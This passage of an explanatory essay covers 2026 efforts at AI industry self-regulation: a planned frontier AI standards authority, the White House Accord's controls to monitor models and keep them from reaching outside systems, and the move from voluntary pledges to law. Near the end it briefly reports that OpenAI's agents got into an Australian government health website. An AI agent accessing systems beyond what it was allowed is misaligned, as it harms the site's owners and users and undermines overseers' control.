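The planners had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. A body that only sets standards could manage with a small staff, but one that runs its own tests would need access to unreleased models and therefore much more backing from the companies.

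Plans for its leadership were also at an early stage. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive. Other candidates under discussion included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR. According to 李, the working group had not yet contacted some of the candidates.

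Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the planned authority's enforcement powers were also unclear. FINRA can expel a firm from the brokerage business because the law requires nearly all brokers to belong to it. A private AI authority could expel a company only from its own membership. Expulsion might matter more if insurers or large customers required membership, as the nuclear operators' insurer does.

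Three leading companies that wrote rules for their competitors without federal supervision would also be more exposed to antitrust claims than stock exchanges and brokers' associations are. Federal supervision protects many of those bodies' rules from such claims.

The companies originally wanted federal backing. White House officials drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 reports that Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government became more involved.

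The companies were waiting for the government to grant the authority they had requested, while it waited for them to reach consensus, much as the Security Council and its Military Staff Committee waited for each other in 1948. The three companies at least had the option of starting without the government, Meta or Nvidia. But if the administration really wanted industry-wide consensus, a body of three would not provide it.

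Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Gomez has an interest in the matter because he competes with these companies, but the worry is reasonable, since testing requirements that Google could easily afford might seriously burden a small developer.

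The planners did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models, which anyone can download, in the first round of evaluations. Those developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. A threshold based on capability would spare small developers, which partly answers Gomez's objection. It would do less to ease the suspicion that members would write the tests to suit themselves, and outsiders could undercut members until their own models reached the threshold.

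Other critics doubt that a new body would change much. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating new organisations without solving the problem. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

By early December 2026 the companies do not appear to have announced the authority's launch. The September reports all describe a plan, even when their headlines suggest it already exists. Altman's reference to the White House promises in November also suggests that the authority was not yet a working forum for negotiating common limits.

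### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, days after the plan for a standards authority became public. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the one-page Accord as a set of four layers. The first is internal controls to monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to stop the models from gaining access to outside systems. The second is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes faults. The third is an independent external auditor, and the fourth is a committee of the company's board.

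Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates, which The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
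| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The Accord's dates make it easier to check than the Seoul commitments, at least on whether a company has an auditor. The quality of the auditor's work is harder to judge. The company chooses and presumably pays the auditor, who may start work a month before the minimum standards are due. If each company writes its own standards, it could pass an audit by following undemanding ones. Outside auditors certified chemical companies' management systems in much the same way, and researchers found no measurable effect on pollution or accidents.

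The Accord sets no penalty for missing a date, and its last item commits companies only to "aim" for a meeting. A company may still hesitate to make false statements about its audits. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important.

The Accord did bring in Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed the federal plan. The table shows which of the main American companies took part in each arrangement, with the Forum's membership taken from its 2024–25 report.

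| | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul commitments | Planning the standards authority | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No | Yes |

All eight companies made the Seoul commitments, which let each set its own thresholds. Only three were planning an authority that might test their models. Meta and Nvidia had opposed government regulation but were willing to sign a page of voluntary controls. The United States similarly signed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to sign the Paris one.

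The Accord and the standards authority could nevertheless support each other. The Accord requires auditors but sets no common qualification for them, and certifying auditors is one of the authority's planned tasks. If the authority also wrote the minimum standards for internal controls, Meta and Nvidia might end up following rules from a body they had not joined, though they would still be free to refuse.

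### From promises to law

Supporters of voluntary bodies argue that these bodies develop practices that governments can later make compulsory. Safety frameworks are the best example. A few companies began writing them in 2023, and the Seoul commitments spread them to others. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish and follow such a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for one from developers of the most advanced models.

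On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced plans to make safety frameworks, independent evaluation and rapid incident notification compulsory for frontier AI companies, with a regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published a draft law or decided which models the law would cover.

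Without the companies' earlier work, legislators would have had to invent these requirements themselves and would have found it harder to dismiss the objection that the rules were impossible to follow. Technical standards can help in the same way. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a project by an accredited American committee to write a formal standard for managing frontier risks. The committee's consensus-based process is open to more people than a working group of three companies, although it may be slower.

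But events outside the consortia probably did more than the frameworks to persuade governments to act. Australia announced its plan on the day it published recommendations from a review of how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website. The government called the incident unacceptable and the company's disclosure inadequate. OpenAI had signed both the Seoul commitments and the Forum's agreement on sharing information, but neither gave Australia a right to be notified promptly.

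Critics say that voluntary promises make people feel safer than they are and give governments an excuse to wait. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that voluntary commitments are insufficient for the risks ahead. They propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil join with the European Union and open their markets only to companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits.

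The American government's conduct partly supports this view. The White House asked the companies to agree among themselves before it would do more, and then presented the Accord as self-policing. However, Trump already opposed broad restrictions on AI, so he might have done no more even if the companies had promised nothing.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Accord and were still calling for stricter limits two months later, which suggests they did not regard it as a substitute for law. They may also want a law for commercial reasons, because it would impose on Meta and smaller competitors the costs they have already accepted. Congress seemed more likely to pass safety legislation after the Democrats' victories in the November elections, which gave the companies a reason to help write it.

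Voluntary pledges have so far worked best as drafts for legislation where a government already wanted to legislate. California could legally require safety frameworks because companies had shown that they could write them. Companies have not yet produced a similar model for a common limit on training, and competition law makes it hard for them to test one together without government permission.
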